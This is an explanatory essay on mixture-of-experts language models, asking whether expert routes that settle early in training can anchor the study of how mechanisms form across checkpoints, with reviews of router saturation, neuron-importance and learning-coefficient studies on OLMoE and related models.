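# Early-settled expert routing as a reference point for tracing how mechanisms form in sparse language models

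## Sparse models, early-settling routes and the study of training checkpoints

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that uses only a fraction of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on each token (a word or fragment of a word). Like most language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers that process a sequence of tokens. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer modifies a little. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. In a conventional, "dense" model, all tokens go through the same feed-forward network. An MoE model replaces that network with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token.

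The appeal of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models is that they save compute. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model with 6.9 billion parameters that uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. In the paper's experiments, MoE models trained about twice as fast as dense models with the same number of active parameters. *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025) lists Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 among the large systems that use the design.

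MoE models also produce a short list of expert numbers for every token in every layer, which dense models don't. Several teams have compared these lists across training checkpoints and reported that much of the assignment settles early. If the token "Tuesday" goes to the same expert from early in training until the end, a researcher might be able to treat that expert as a fixed point and watch a mechanism form inside it. Some evidence supports this idea, but other evidence suggests that experts reorganize internally while their tokens stay the same, or that routes reflect the geometry of the token vectors and have little to do with mechanisms.

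### Inside an MoE layer

Muennighoff and colleagues write the output of an MoE layer for a token vector *x* as

$$\text{MoE}(x)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Top-}k(r(x))}\text{softmax}(r(x))_i\;E_i(x)$$

Here *r* is the router, a learned linear map that gives each expert a score. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one over all the experts. Top-*k* keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, and *E<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*. The layer multiplies the output of each chosen expert by its weight and adds the results.

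OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token. When the token "Tuesday" is processed in layer 7, the router takes the token's vector from the attention step and computes a score for each expert. Expert 37 scores highest, as it did for every occurrence of "Tuesday" in a sample of web text, and for "Sunday", "Thursday" and "Christmas" as well. With invented numbers, expert 37 might get a weight of 0.3 and the seven other chosen experts weights between 0.02 and 0.08. Each of the eight computes an output from the same vector, and the other 56 are not used. The layer multiplies each output by its weight, sums the results and adds the sum to the token's vector, which moves on to the next layer, where another router chooses among another 64 experts. The eight chosen experts are the token's route in layer 7, and the sequence of such choices through all 16 layers is its routing path.

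A router with no constraint can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so developers add a load-balancing loss, a penalty that rises as the experts' shares of tokens become more unequal.

An expert in turn consists of neurons, 1,024 of them in OLMoE. Each neuron computes one number from the token's vector, its activation, and adds to the expert's output a vector of its own multiplied by that number. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, accordingly write what neuron *i* of expert *e* contributes to the layer as a product of three factors:

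$$c_i^e = p^e \, a_i^e \, w_i^e$$

The first factor is the weight that the router gives the expert, the second is the neuron's activation and the third is the neuron's output vector. All three change during training, which makes it hard to trace a mechanism over time.

### Following a network as it learns

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher can run the same text through checkpoints saved after, say, 20 billion and 200 billion training tokens and compare the model's internal computations.

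Choosing what to compare is harder. Neurons can be counted directly in the weights, but many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore often work with features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, usually as directions in its activation space. A sparse autoencoder, one tool for finding features, is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A circuit, or mechanism, is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

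Researchers show that a component belongs to a circuit by intervening on it. In activation patching, for instance, they run the model on "The capital of France is", record one component's activation, and paste it into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component has a causal role in recalling the fact.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, defines developmental interpretability as the study of how such mechanisms form, evolve and stabilize during training. Ordinary mechanistic interpretability studies the finished model. The developmental version also has a safety aim, which is to recognise unwanted mechanisms early enough to intervene during training. This is still more a research goal than an established practice, and Kendiukhov calls the field nascent.

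Its standard example, from dense models, is the induction head, an attention component that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a passage contains the name "Nadia Petrov" and, some lines later, "Nadia" again. A head in a lower layer has already recorded in the vector for "Petrov" that "Nadia" came just before it. The induction head matches the current "Nadia" against that information, attends to "Petrov", and raises the probability of "Petrov" as the next token.

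Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers in 2022. By Kendiukhov's account, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed at the same time. Over that stretch, the models' in-context learning, meaning how much the preceding text helps them predict the next token, rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4. The heads that record the previous token appeared before the induction heads that depend on them.

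### What has to stay the same

Researchers can trace how induction heads form because the test for induction doesn't depend on any particular weights. They can give any checkpoint a text with a repeated passage and measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The score means the same thing at every stage of training. There is no such test for most of what feed-forward layers do.

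If a neuron's contribution for the token "Tuesday" doubles between two checkpoints, the difference could have several causes. The neuron's own weights may have changed, or the router may have given the whole expert more weight. The layers below have also been learning, so the neuron now receives a different vector for "Tuesday". The layers above may also use the neuron's output differently, in which case even an unchanged contribution would have a different effect.

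A researcher who wants to attribute a change to one component therefore needs an anchor: something to identify at many checkpoints and to use as a fixed reference for measuring the rest. It has to meet three requirements:

1. The researcher can locate it at both checkpoints.
2. It receives the same inputs at both.
3. The researcher can read its function in the same way at both, with a measure whose meaning has not shifted in between.

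Experts meet the location requirement almost automatically. Within one training run, expert 37 of layer 7 is always the same block of weights, which training modifies in place. This does not hold between runs that start from different random weights, because expert 37 in one run need not correspond to expert 37 in the other.

Settled routing helps meet the requirement of equal inputs. This requirement is rarely a problem in a dense model, because the feed-forward network processes every token at every checkpoint. An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. If the router keeps changing its choices, comparing expert 37 early and late in training means comparing its work on two different sets of tokens. Settled routes would remove that objection. They would also give the researcher a unit that a dense model does not offer, with about a thousand neurons and a limited, known set of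 tokens to process. However, the vectors that represent those tokens would still change for as long as the lower layers kept learning.

Stable routing doesn't help determine what an expert does, because an expert could receive the token "Tuesday" throughout training but process it differently early on than later. Zhou and colleagues report that the ranking of neurons by importance keeps changing during pre-training, even where routing barely changes.

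### The evidence that routes settle early

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, reported early settling in a model with 32 experts per MoE layer, of which each token uses two. They took single tokens that occur in many different contexts, such as "ed" and "an", and plotted what share of their occurrences went to each expert at different checkpoints. The shares were nearly identical across checkpoints, even though the team had changed the training partway through, cutting the share of code in the data from 52 percent to 20 percent or less and replacing an objective that included filling in masked spans of text with plain next-token prediction.

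Their explanation is that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending that token to an unfamiliar expert raises the prediction error, so training pushes the router back to its old choice. This is plausible, but they didn't test it experimentally. They also inferred that the model learns its routes "at the warmup stage or so", the opening phase of training in which the learning rate climbs. Their data can't confirm this, because warm-up lasted 10,000 steps, or roughly 20 billion tokens, and for lack of storage they kept a checkpoint only every 200 billion tokens. In the one MoE layer they plotted by default (the third of four), these tokens had stable routes by the earliest checkpoint in the comparison, but the plots don't show when the routes became stable.

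Muennighoff and colleagues turned the observation into a number. Their measure, router saturation, compares the experts chosen at a checkpoint *t* with those chosen at the final checkpoint *T*:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{kN}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|R_n(t)\cap R_n(T)\right|$$

*S*(*t*) is the saturation, *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *R<sub>n</sub>*(*t*) is the set of *k* experts that the router picks for token *n* at checkpoint *t*. The formula counts the experts shared by the early and final sets for each token, averages the counts over all tokens, and divides by *k* so that full agreement gives 1.

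On a sample of web text, saturation in OLMoE reached up to about 60 percent at the checkpoint that the authors label 1 percent of pre-training, and up to about 80 percent at 40 percent of pre-training. (They equate the 1 percent mark with 5,000 steps or 20 billion tokens. In a run of 5.1 trillion tokens that is nearer 0.4 percent.)

As a baseline for both figures, a router that picked 8 of 64 experts at random would match the final choice 12.5 percent of the time, or one expert in eight. A saturation of 60 percent means that a token shares an average of 4.8 of its eight experts with its final route, and 80 percent means 6.4. So in the best-settled layers, well under 1 percent of the way through training, the average token already has more than half of its final experts, far more than chance would give. With 60 percent of the run still ahead, however, an average of 1.6 of each token's eight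 experts have yet to be replaced.

"Up to" matters here as well, because later layers settled sooner and the first layer settled much more slowly than the others. The highest-scoring expert also settled more slowly than the set of eight, so the order of experts within a route is less stable than its membership. The measure also leaves out the weights, so even at full saturation the router could still change how much each chosen expert counts.

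Kang and colleagues computed the same measure for FLAME-MoE, a family of seven models with between 38 million and 1.7 billion active parameters. In the largest model, most layers passed 70 percent by the midpoint of training, after a steep rise in the first few thousand of about 11,000 steps. Deeper layers again settled faster. Unlike Muennighoff and colleagues, they found higher agreement among the top-ranked experts alone than across the whole set. Their baseline also differs slightly, because the router chooses only six of the eight experts that serve each token. The other two are shared experts, which process every token. Random agreement on the six chosen experts would be a little under 10 percent.

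These percentages are not directly comparable with OLMoE's. The largest FLAME-MoE model trained on 23 billion tokens in total, barely more than OLMoE had processed by step 5,000. Its training midpoint falls at around 12 billion tokens, so the 70 percent figure compares two routers about 12 billion tokens apart. OLMoE's 60 percent is lower, but it compares two routers five trillion tokens apart, so it is a much stronger sign of persistence.

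Within the FLAME-MoE family, routing settled more slowly in the larger models, particularly in their early layers. It is unclear how far the pattern carries over to commercial MoE models many times larger, and outsiders mostly lack the intermediate checkpoints they would need to find out.

### The checkpoints that outside researchers can use

Research on what happens behind the routes depends on a few open series of training checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues used three of them, OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella, which the table lists alongside the largest FLAME-MoE model.

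| Model | MoE layers | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Neurons per expert | Pre-training checkpoints | Later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 34, from 20 billion to 5 trillion tokens | 5 from a separate second stage, then Base, SFT, DPO, Instruct |
| OpenMoE-8B | 4 | 32 | 2 | 8,192 | 7, from 200 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens | None in this series |
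| Instella | 26 | 64 | 6, plus a shared branch | 1,408 | 3, by stage: Pretrain, Midtrain, Base | SFT, DPO, Think |
| FLAME-MoE (largest) | 17 | 64 | 6, plus 2 shared | 1,408 | 10, evenly spaced up to 23 billion tokens | None |

The later checkpoints come from post-training, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. "Base" is the model before either of these stages.

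OLMoE has by far the densest record of pre-training, with 34 checkpoints from the September 2024 version. Its second-stage and post-training checkpoints come from the January 2025 version, so a researcher can compare neighbouring checkpoints within each series but cannot follow one expert from the first training step to the finished assistant.

OpenMoE has few checkpoints and few MoE layers, and its experts are much larger. It also caps how many tokens an expert can take at once and drops the surplus. The experts a router selects for a token can therefore differ from those that process it, and Zhou and colleagues counted only the experts that processed each token.

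Instella has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them per token. Its developers released weights from every major stage, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). That makes it valuable for studying post-training, since all the stages belong to one model. But the series that Zhou and colleagues analysed has only one checkpoint from the main phase of pre-training, so it can't show how routes form.

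The spacing of the checkpoints also limits which mechanisms researchers can observe forming. In Olsson's dense models, induction heads appeared at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If MoE models acquire them at a similar point, the heads are already in place by the first checkpoints of OLMoE, at 20 billion tokens, and OpenMoE, at 200 billion. The largest FLAME-MoE model has a checkpoint about every 2.3 billion tokens, which would cover the period when the heads form, but its training ends roughly where OLMoE's checkpoints begin.

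## The case for settled routes as fixed reference points

The case for using experts as reference points assumes that training settles a model's coarse structure before its fine structure. If the experts divide up their work early in training, while the neurons inside them take much longer to settle, a researcher can treat that division as fixed and trace how the neurons develop within it.

### Experts settled before neurons in two small models

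Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, reported this order in two models they trained from scratch. One was a Switch Transformer, an MoE model that sends each token to one of 16 experts in each MoE layer. The other was T5, a dense model with a similar architecture. They trained each model for 200,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 5,000.

To describe what an expert does in a way they could recompute at every checkpoint, the researchers assembled 576 yes-or-no tasks. Most involve deciding which of two senses a word has in a sentence. Others involve judging whether a factual statement is correct, and eight come from standard language benchmarks. For each neuron, the researchers calculated how well its activation alone separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, on a scale from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect). An expert's score on a task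 is the average of its neurons' scores.

For each task, they then ranked the experts in a layer by score and correlated the ranking with the one at the next checkpoint. This correlation, the "stabilization score", is 1 when the order doesn't change. It reached 0.9 for experts at about 15 percent of training, or step 30,000, and for individual neurons, ranked the same way, at about 75 percent.

Averaging over many neurons can't account for the whole effect, even if an average is always steadier than a single neuron. Zhang and colleagues also divided the neurons at random into groups the size of an expert, and these groups settled more slowly than the real experts.

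The T5 result is weaker evidence for anchors than the Switch Transformer result. T5 has no experts, so the team used correlations between its neurons to sort them into expert-like groups. They took this grouping from the last checkpoint, so someone following the run at 15 percent could not have known which neurons belonged together. The Switch Transformer avoids this problem because its designers set the boundaries between experts before training starts. But the share of its experts with a concentration of specialised neurons swung widely around step 20,000 and settled later than in T5.

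A second limitation, which affects both models, is that the score compares only neighbouring checkpoints, so it measures how fast the ranking changes, not how far it has moved in total. The run has 34 checkpoint intervals after step 30,000. If each had a correlation of 0.9 and the changes were independent, the correlation between the rankings at step 30,000 and at the end would be 0.9 to the power of 34, or about 0.03. The true figure must be higher, since the scores kept rising, but the published curves don't show it.

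The same paper shows some sign of slow drift. In the Switch Transformer's lowest MoE layer, tasks about similar words quickly came to rely on the same experts and continued to do so until the end of training. In three higher layers, the same pattern appeared early and then faded completely. So at least some experts in those layers changed which word-sense tasks they were best at after they had seemed organized.

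Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the groups affect the model's output. In T5, they added noise to the highest-scoring tenth of the groups in the last four layers, about 3 percent of all groups. Accuracy on language tasks fell by nearly 30 percent, to about the level of guessing. Adding noise to the same number of individually selected neurons reduced accuracy less once the share of neurons passed 6 percent. The effect in the Switch Transformer was much smaller. When they restricted its last four layers to the experts specialised in a task and fine-tuned the model, average accuracy was 74.5 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for an equal number of other experts and 73.2 percent with no restriction.

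### A persistent core of neurons in OLMoE

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, looked for early stability in a much larger model. They followed OLMoE through 1.2 million training steps and compared it with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developer, over 600,000 steps.

Their test material was 906 facts and associations, covering 12 relations such as a country's capital, the opposite of an adjective and the gender associated with an occupation. Each comes as a sentence to complete, for instance "The capital of France is the city of". For every neuron *v*, they calculated how much it helps with the correct completion *w*:

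$$I(v)=\log p(w\mid x+\text{output}_v)-\log p(w\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the token's vector, and output<sub>*v*</sub> is what the neuron adds to it, including the router's weight for the neuron's expert. If the neuron's output raises the probability of "Paris" from 10 to 12 percent, the neuron scores log 1.2, or about 0.18. This log-probability attribution score measures how much a single neuron raises the log-probability of the answer.

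At the coarsest level, OLMoE settled very early. Summarizing the scores by layer gives a profile of 16 numbers, each showing how much one layer contributes. Between steps 10,000 and 600,000, the profiles of different checkpoints had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.54 for OLMo. Wang and colleagues estimate that OLMoE's profile locks in after fewer than 100,000 steps, about 8 percent of its run.

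Individual neurons took longer to settle. At each checkpoint, the team took the 1 percent of neurons with the highest scores and measured their overlap with the top 1 percent at the next checkpoint. Overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. In OLMoE's experts, it was 27 percent at step 70,000, fell to 17.1 percent at step 200,000 and rose to 44.2 percent by the end. In the dense model, it peaked at 10.2 percent and then fell to 4.9 percent. Two random sets would overlap by about half a percent.

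These percentages understate how similar the sets are, because the denominator includes both each replaced neuron and its replacement. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 44.2 percent share 61 percent of their members. The dense model's overlap of 4.9 percent means that its sets share 9 percent.

| Measure | OLMoE | OLMo-7B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top 1% of feed-forward neurons, last checkpoints | 44.2% | 4.9% |
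| Overlap of top 1% of attention neurons, last checkpoints | 57.7% | 15.1% |
| Average correlation of feed-forward layer profiles, steps 10,000 to 600,000 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Fall in accuracy with the most important attention head masked | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| Fall in accuracy with the ten most important heads masked | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| Fall in accuracy with the top 1% of feed-forward neurons masked | 35.47% | 96.19% |

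Wang and colleagues describe the dip to 17.1 percent as a phase of refinement, between an early phase of exploration and a long one of consolidation. But the dip may have a simpler explanation, because the gap between the checkpoints they compare seems to widen from roughly 10,000 steps to 100,000 at around step 100,000. More neurons will drop out of the top 1 percent over a longer gap, even if the rate of change is constant. The later climb from 17.1 to 44.2 percent is harder to explain without consolidation, but developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and smaller updates would also make neighbouring checkpoints more alike.

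They also report that 1 percent of OLMoE's neurons receive nearly half of all gains in importance at each step (48.9 percent on average, against 26.4 percent in OLMo), and they conclude that training keeps reinforcing the same core. But they select the 1 percent afresh at each checkpoint, choosing the neurons that gained most, so the measure shows that gains are concentrated but not that they go to the same neurons each time. The evidence for a lasting core is the overlap and the finding that about 13 percent of the top neurons remained among the top from step 100,000 to step 300,000, against 0.4 percent by chance.

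The masking experiments in the last three rows of the table test how much a model depends on its most important parts. Accuracy is how often the correct word is among the model's ten most likely completions. OLMoE lost far less accuracy than OLMo, and Wang and colleagues infer that MoE training spreads knowledge across more components. The attention result is striking because OLMoE has a quarter as many heads as OLMo, so masking ten removes a larger share of them. The comparison of feed-forward neurons is less even because only an eighth of OLMoE's expert neurons run for any given token, so many of the masked neurons would have been idle anyway.

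It is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the MoE design, because the comparison includes only one model of each kind and the two differ in several other ways. OLMoE's training data contained more code and mathematics, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. OLMoE also has half as many layers as OLMo and uses 1.3 billion parameters per token, compared with OLMo's 7 billion.

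If a core of neurons persists inside OLMoE's experts, a researcher who wants to use those experts as anchors has something to follow, and the cause of that stability is less important. The cause matters for whether other MoE models would behave the same way. The scores come from only 906 short completions, and Zhou and colleagues found much more turnover in the same model with a different measure of importance. Wang and colleagues did not track the routes, so their results support using an expert as an anchor only when combined with the separate evidence on router saturation.

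### Can researchers read what a single expert does?

A stable expert is of little use as a reference point if it does many unrelated things. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts in fully trained models have functions that people can describe in a sentence.

They first tested whether a simple classifier could recognise a concept, such as a LaTeX subscript or an adverb, from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. The tests covered 58 concepts in six MoE and six dense models. With a single neuron, the classifiers did much better on experts than on dense feed-forward layers, and they did best on the models that use the smallest fraction of their experts. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, even though the dense model has far more neurons active per token.

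The test's design somewhat favours the MoE models. Herbst and colleagues report the best component they found for each concept, chosen from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 layers in OLMo-7B, and the best of 1,024 will score higher by luck alone. They also tested each expert only on tokens its router had sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. This second feature is harmless for anchoring, since a researcher would look at an expert only on its own tokens.

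Herbst and colleagues then had a language model write a label for every expert in 14 layers of three models, including eight layers of OLMoE. For each expert, the labelling model was given the 20 text snippets in which the expert's output was largest and the words that output made more likely. A second model used the label to judge which of 20 new snippets fitted it. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. One OLMoE expert in layer 1 completes chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine". Another, in layer 15, supplies closing braces in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, and that earlier descriptions of them as experts on broad subjects or on particular tokens are both incomplete.

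Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels describe what experts contribute to the output by writing new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts, working only from the labels. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the tested expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer, or one of the eight largest. The top-eight criterion is weak because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so an expert nearly meets it just by being selected. In the more informative control, which used sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select the tested expert in 80 percent of cases. The team measured contributions without removing the expert, so they haven't shown that the prediction depends on it.

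Some labels were wrong. One OLMoE expert was labelled as predicting verbs of achievement because its top snippets happened to include "defeat" and "prevail". It also responded to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the label scored only 0.18. A researcher who labelled such an expert at two checkpoints might get different labels because the sampled verbs differed, and mistake that for a change in function.

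All of this evidence comes from released models. Herbst and colleagues did not apply their labels to training checkpoints, so it is unknown how early in training an expert acquires a function that a short label can describe.

### Tracing a mechanism from a fixed expert

Suppose a researcher wants to know when OLMoE learned to close braces in LaTeX. The finished model has an expert for it, number 17 in layer 15. The tracing would go roughly like this:

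1. **Fix the text.** The researcher collects LaTeX passages and runs exactly the same tokens through every checkpoint.
2. **Fix the token set.** She records where the router selects expert 17 at each checkpoint and keeps the positions at which it does so throughout, or from some early checkpoint onwards.
3. **Measure the function.** At each checkpoint, she measures how much expert 17 raises the probability of the closing brace at those positions, and how much worse the model predicts when she removes the expert's output.
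4. **Date the changes.** She looks for the interval between checkpoints in which the measurements move by more than they vary between samples of text.
5. **Compare.** She repeats the measurements for other experts in the layer and for passages without LaTeX, to rule out a change that affects the whole model.

The fixed-text part of this is clearly feasible, since Zhou and colleagues ran identical token sequences through all of OLMoE's pre-training checkpoints.

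In a hypothetical example, an expert whose routing settled early might raise the probability of a closing brace by 1 percentage point at step 5,000, 2 points at step 50,000 and 30 points at step 100,000. A researcher could then tell that most of the change happened between the last two checkpoints, and that it wasn't caused by a change in which tokens the expert received.

Choosing the expert from the finished model, as here, works for reconstructing how a known mechanism formed. Detecting a mechanism during training requires choosing the expert from an early checkpoint, without knowing what that expert will become.

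Token positions that keep the same expert throughout training are not a random sample. They may be the easy cases, where the route and the model's handling of the token both settle early. Leaving out the others could make the mechanism look older and more stable than it is. The researcher should therefore report what share of the expert's final tokens she kept, and check whether the excluded tokens give a different date for the mechanism's formation.

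A researcher can check whether a change in expert 17's contribution came from the layers below by copying the expert's early weights into the late model. If the late model still closes its braces, the change was mostly outside the expert.

### A measure that needs no label

Step 3 requires a researcher to know what she is looking for. She can use the local learning coefficient, which Lau and colleagues introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), to detect changes in a set of weights without first describing what those weights do. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

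The coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a model's weights. Some settings near the current weights keep the loss, the model's average prediction error, within a small tolerance *t* of its present value. The coefficient is the rate at which the volume of these settings shrinks as *t* shrinks.

A model with one weight *w* shows how this works. If the loss is *w*² and the tolerance is *t*, the acceptable settings lie between −√*t* and √*t*. Halving the tolerance divides the length of this range by 2^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, halving the tolerance divides the length by only 2^(1/4), so the coefficient is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0. In a regular statistical model with *d* weights, the coefficient is *d*/2, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) sets out, but in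 general it can be smaller. A lower coefficient means that more ways of varying the weights leave the loss unchanged, and in that sense the model is simpler.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the measure to parts of a model. Their refined coefficient for a chosen set of weights *V* on a chosen body of data *q* is

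$$\lambda(w^*;V,q)=-\lim_{t\to 0^+}\log_2\frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

The current weights of the whole model are *w*\*. The volume vol(*t*) covers only settings of *V*, with all other weights frozen. The tolerance applies only to the loss on *q*, so the same component can have a high coefficient on code and a low one on novels.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer. Researchers instead make small random changes to the weights, using gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point, and record how much the loss rises on average:

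$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here *ℓ<sub>n</sub>* is the loss on *n* samples, the expectation is over the nearby weight settings that the procedure visits, and *β* controls how strongly the loss restricts which settings it visits. If the loss barely rises at these settings, the weights are loosely constrained and the estimate is low.

The theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, but a model partway through training is generally not at one. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their estimates for transformers are accurate, but they have reason to believe that the order is right when they compare two heads. That is enough for dating changes, which depends more on the shape of a curve than on its height.

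### What the coefficient showed for attention heads

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) first applied the coefficient to a whole language model, with about 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. They estimated the coefficient throughout training, treated plateaus in the curve as boundaries between stages, and then looked for matching changes in the model.

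Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Heads that attend to the previous token developed after that, and induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change corresponding to the fifth and last stage. The coefficient divided training into stages that mostly made sense, and finding the boundaries didn't require knowing about induction heads.

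Wang, Hoogland and colleagues then used the refined version to give each attention head in the same kind of model its own curve. The curves started out similar but diverged during training. When the researchers grouped them by shape with a clustering algorithm, the groups matched the functions that other tests had identified for the heads, such as attending to the previous token or continuing repeated patterns. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many token sequences.

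The team say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone. This is an example of the developmental approach's central claim, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it: properties that are hard to analyse at one checkpoint can become understandable through how they develop.

At the end of training, two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient than the other on code. Removing each head in turn confirmed the difference, since the head with the higher coefficient mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code.

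The most relevant result for anchors is that a first-layer head changed function during training. At step 8,500, it helped predict one set of short token sequences. By the end of training, removing it mainly damaged the matching of closing brackets, and it had begun to pass information to a second-layer head that specialises in brackets. The team noticed the change because the head's coefficient fell on data generated by a simpler, one-layer model, meaning the head now held less information about simple sequences. They confirmed the change by replacing activations along the path between the two heads.

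An attention head processes every token at every checkpoint, so this head's location and set of tokens stayed fixed while its function changed. This is a success for tracing, because the fixed head made the change visible. The same could happen inside an expert whose route has settled.

### From attention heads to experts

Literature searches found no study that applies the refined coefficient to the experts of an MoE model. Related work mostly uses small models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibility, another per-component measure, through the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. *Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient to choose training data so that a small model learns one of two algorithms for checking whether parentheses balance. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies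 singular learning theory to much larger models.

For the LaTeX expert, *V* would be the weights of expert 17 in layer 15, and *q* would be the fixed LaTeX passages, with the loss counted at the chosen positions. The researcher would estimate the coefficient at all 34 OLMoE checkpoints and plot one curve for LaTeX and one for ordinary text. A rise in the LaTeX curve alone would suggest that the expert was gaining information specific to LaTeX. A plateau would mark a possible boundary between stages, and she could use the measurements in step 3 to find out what had changed there.

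The expert has about 6.3 million weights, twice as many as the entire model in the attention-head experiments. Running the estimate for one expert at 34 checkpoints is computationally manageable, but covering all 1,024 experts would require almost 35,000 separate estimates.

The theory is also harder to apply to experts in lower layers, because it assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights. A small change to an expert in layer 3 alters the vectors that reach the routers above it, which can cause a router to select a different expert and make the loss jump. Expert 17 avoids this problem because it is in layer 15, OLMoE's last, and has no routers above it.

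Settled routes are particularly useful for this measure. Suppose the router starts sending expert 17 half as many of the LaTeX tokens, while the expert handles those it still receives exactly as before. Changes to the expert's weights now affect the average loss about half as much. In theory, multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the coefficient unchanged, but the estimate changes because the procedure also pulls the weights back towards their starting point, and that pull has more effect when the loss is less sensitive to the weights. The estimated complexity would fall, and a researcher who hadn't checked the routes could mistake this for a simplification inside the expert. Keeping only the positions whose route stays the same removes this source of error, though she would still have to record the expert's router weight at each checkpoint.

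## The case that experts keep reorganizing behind settled routes

The most direct evidence that experts change internally while their routing stays stable comes from Zhou and colleagues. They scored the importance of every expert neuron at each checkpoint of OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella, and found that the ranking of neurons changed even between pre-training checkpoints where each expert's share of the tokens barely changed. However, they judged routing stable by how many tokens each expert received, not which ones, so some of the change they found may come from the router sending experts different tokens.

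### Scoring a neuron

For each token, a neuron adds a vector to the layer's output: the router's weight for its expert, times its activation, times its output vector. Zhou and colleagues take the length of that vector as the size of the neuron's contribution. The first two factors are plain numbers, so the squared length is the square of their product times the squared length of the output vector. The output vector is the same for every token at a given checkpoint, so it can come out of the sum. Adding up the squares over all tokens and taking the square root gives the importance score:

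$$I_i^e(D)=\left(\sum_{t\in D}\left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2\right)^{1/2}\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

*D* is a body of text from one domain, such as code or medicine. The weight *p<sup>e</sup>*(*t*) is zero for tokens that the router doesn't send to expert *e*. The last factor is the length of the neuron's output vector.

In an invented example, a text has three tokens. The router gives the expert a weight of 0.3 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and doesn't send it the third. The neuron's activations on the first two are 2 and 4, so the products are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.52, and the square root of that is 0.72. With an output vector of length 0.5, the neuron scores 0.36. If the router had also sent the third token to this expert, with the same weight and activation as the first, the score would have been 0.47. A neuron can therefore gain importance without changing, because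 its expert receives more tokens.

The score measures how much a neuron adds, not whether the addition helps the prediction. A neuron could therefore score highly even if another neuron cancels its effect. To address this, Zhou and colleagues removed the top-scoring tenth of neurons for one domain at a time from six finished models. OLMoE solved 68 percent of a set of school maths problems before they removed its maths neurons and none afterwards. When they removed a random tenth instead, it still solved 54 percent. High-scoring neurons therefore matter to the finished model, but the removals don't show whether those neurons correspond to features. The team did not repeat the removals on pre-training checkpoints.

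### Change from one checkpoint to the next

Zhou and colleagues followed the scores through training by running eleven groups of text through every checkpoint. The groups were chat, maths, medicine and Chinese, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version, plus code, finance and law. Each group had 64 documents for choosing which cases to examine and another 64 for checking the results.

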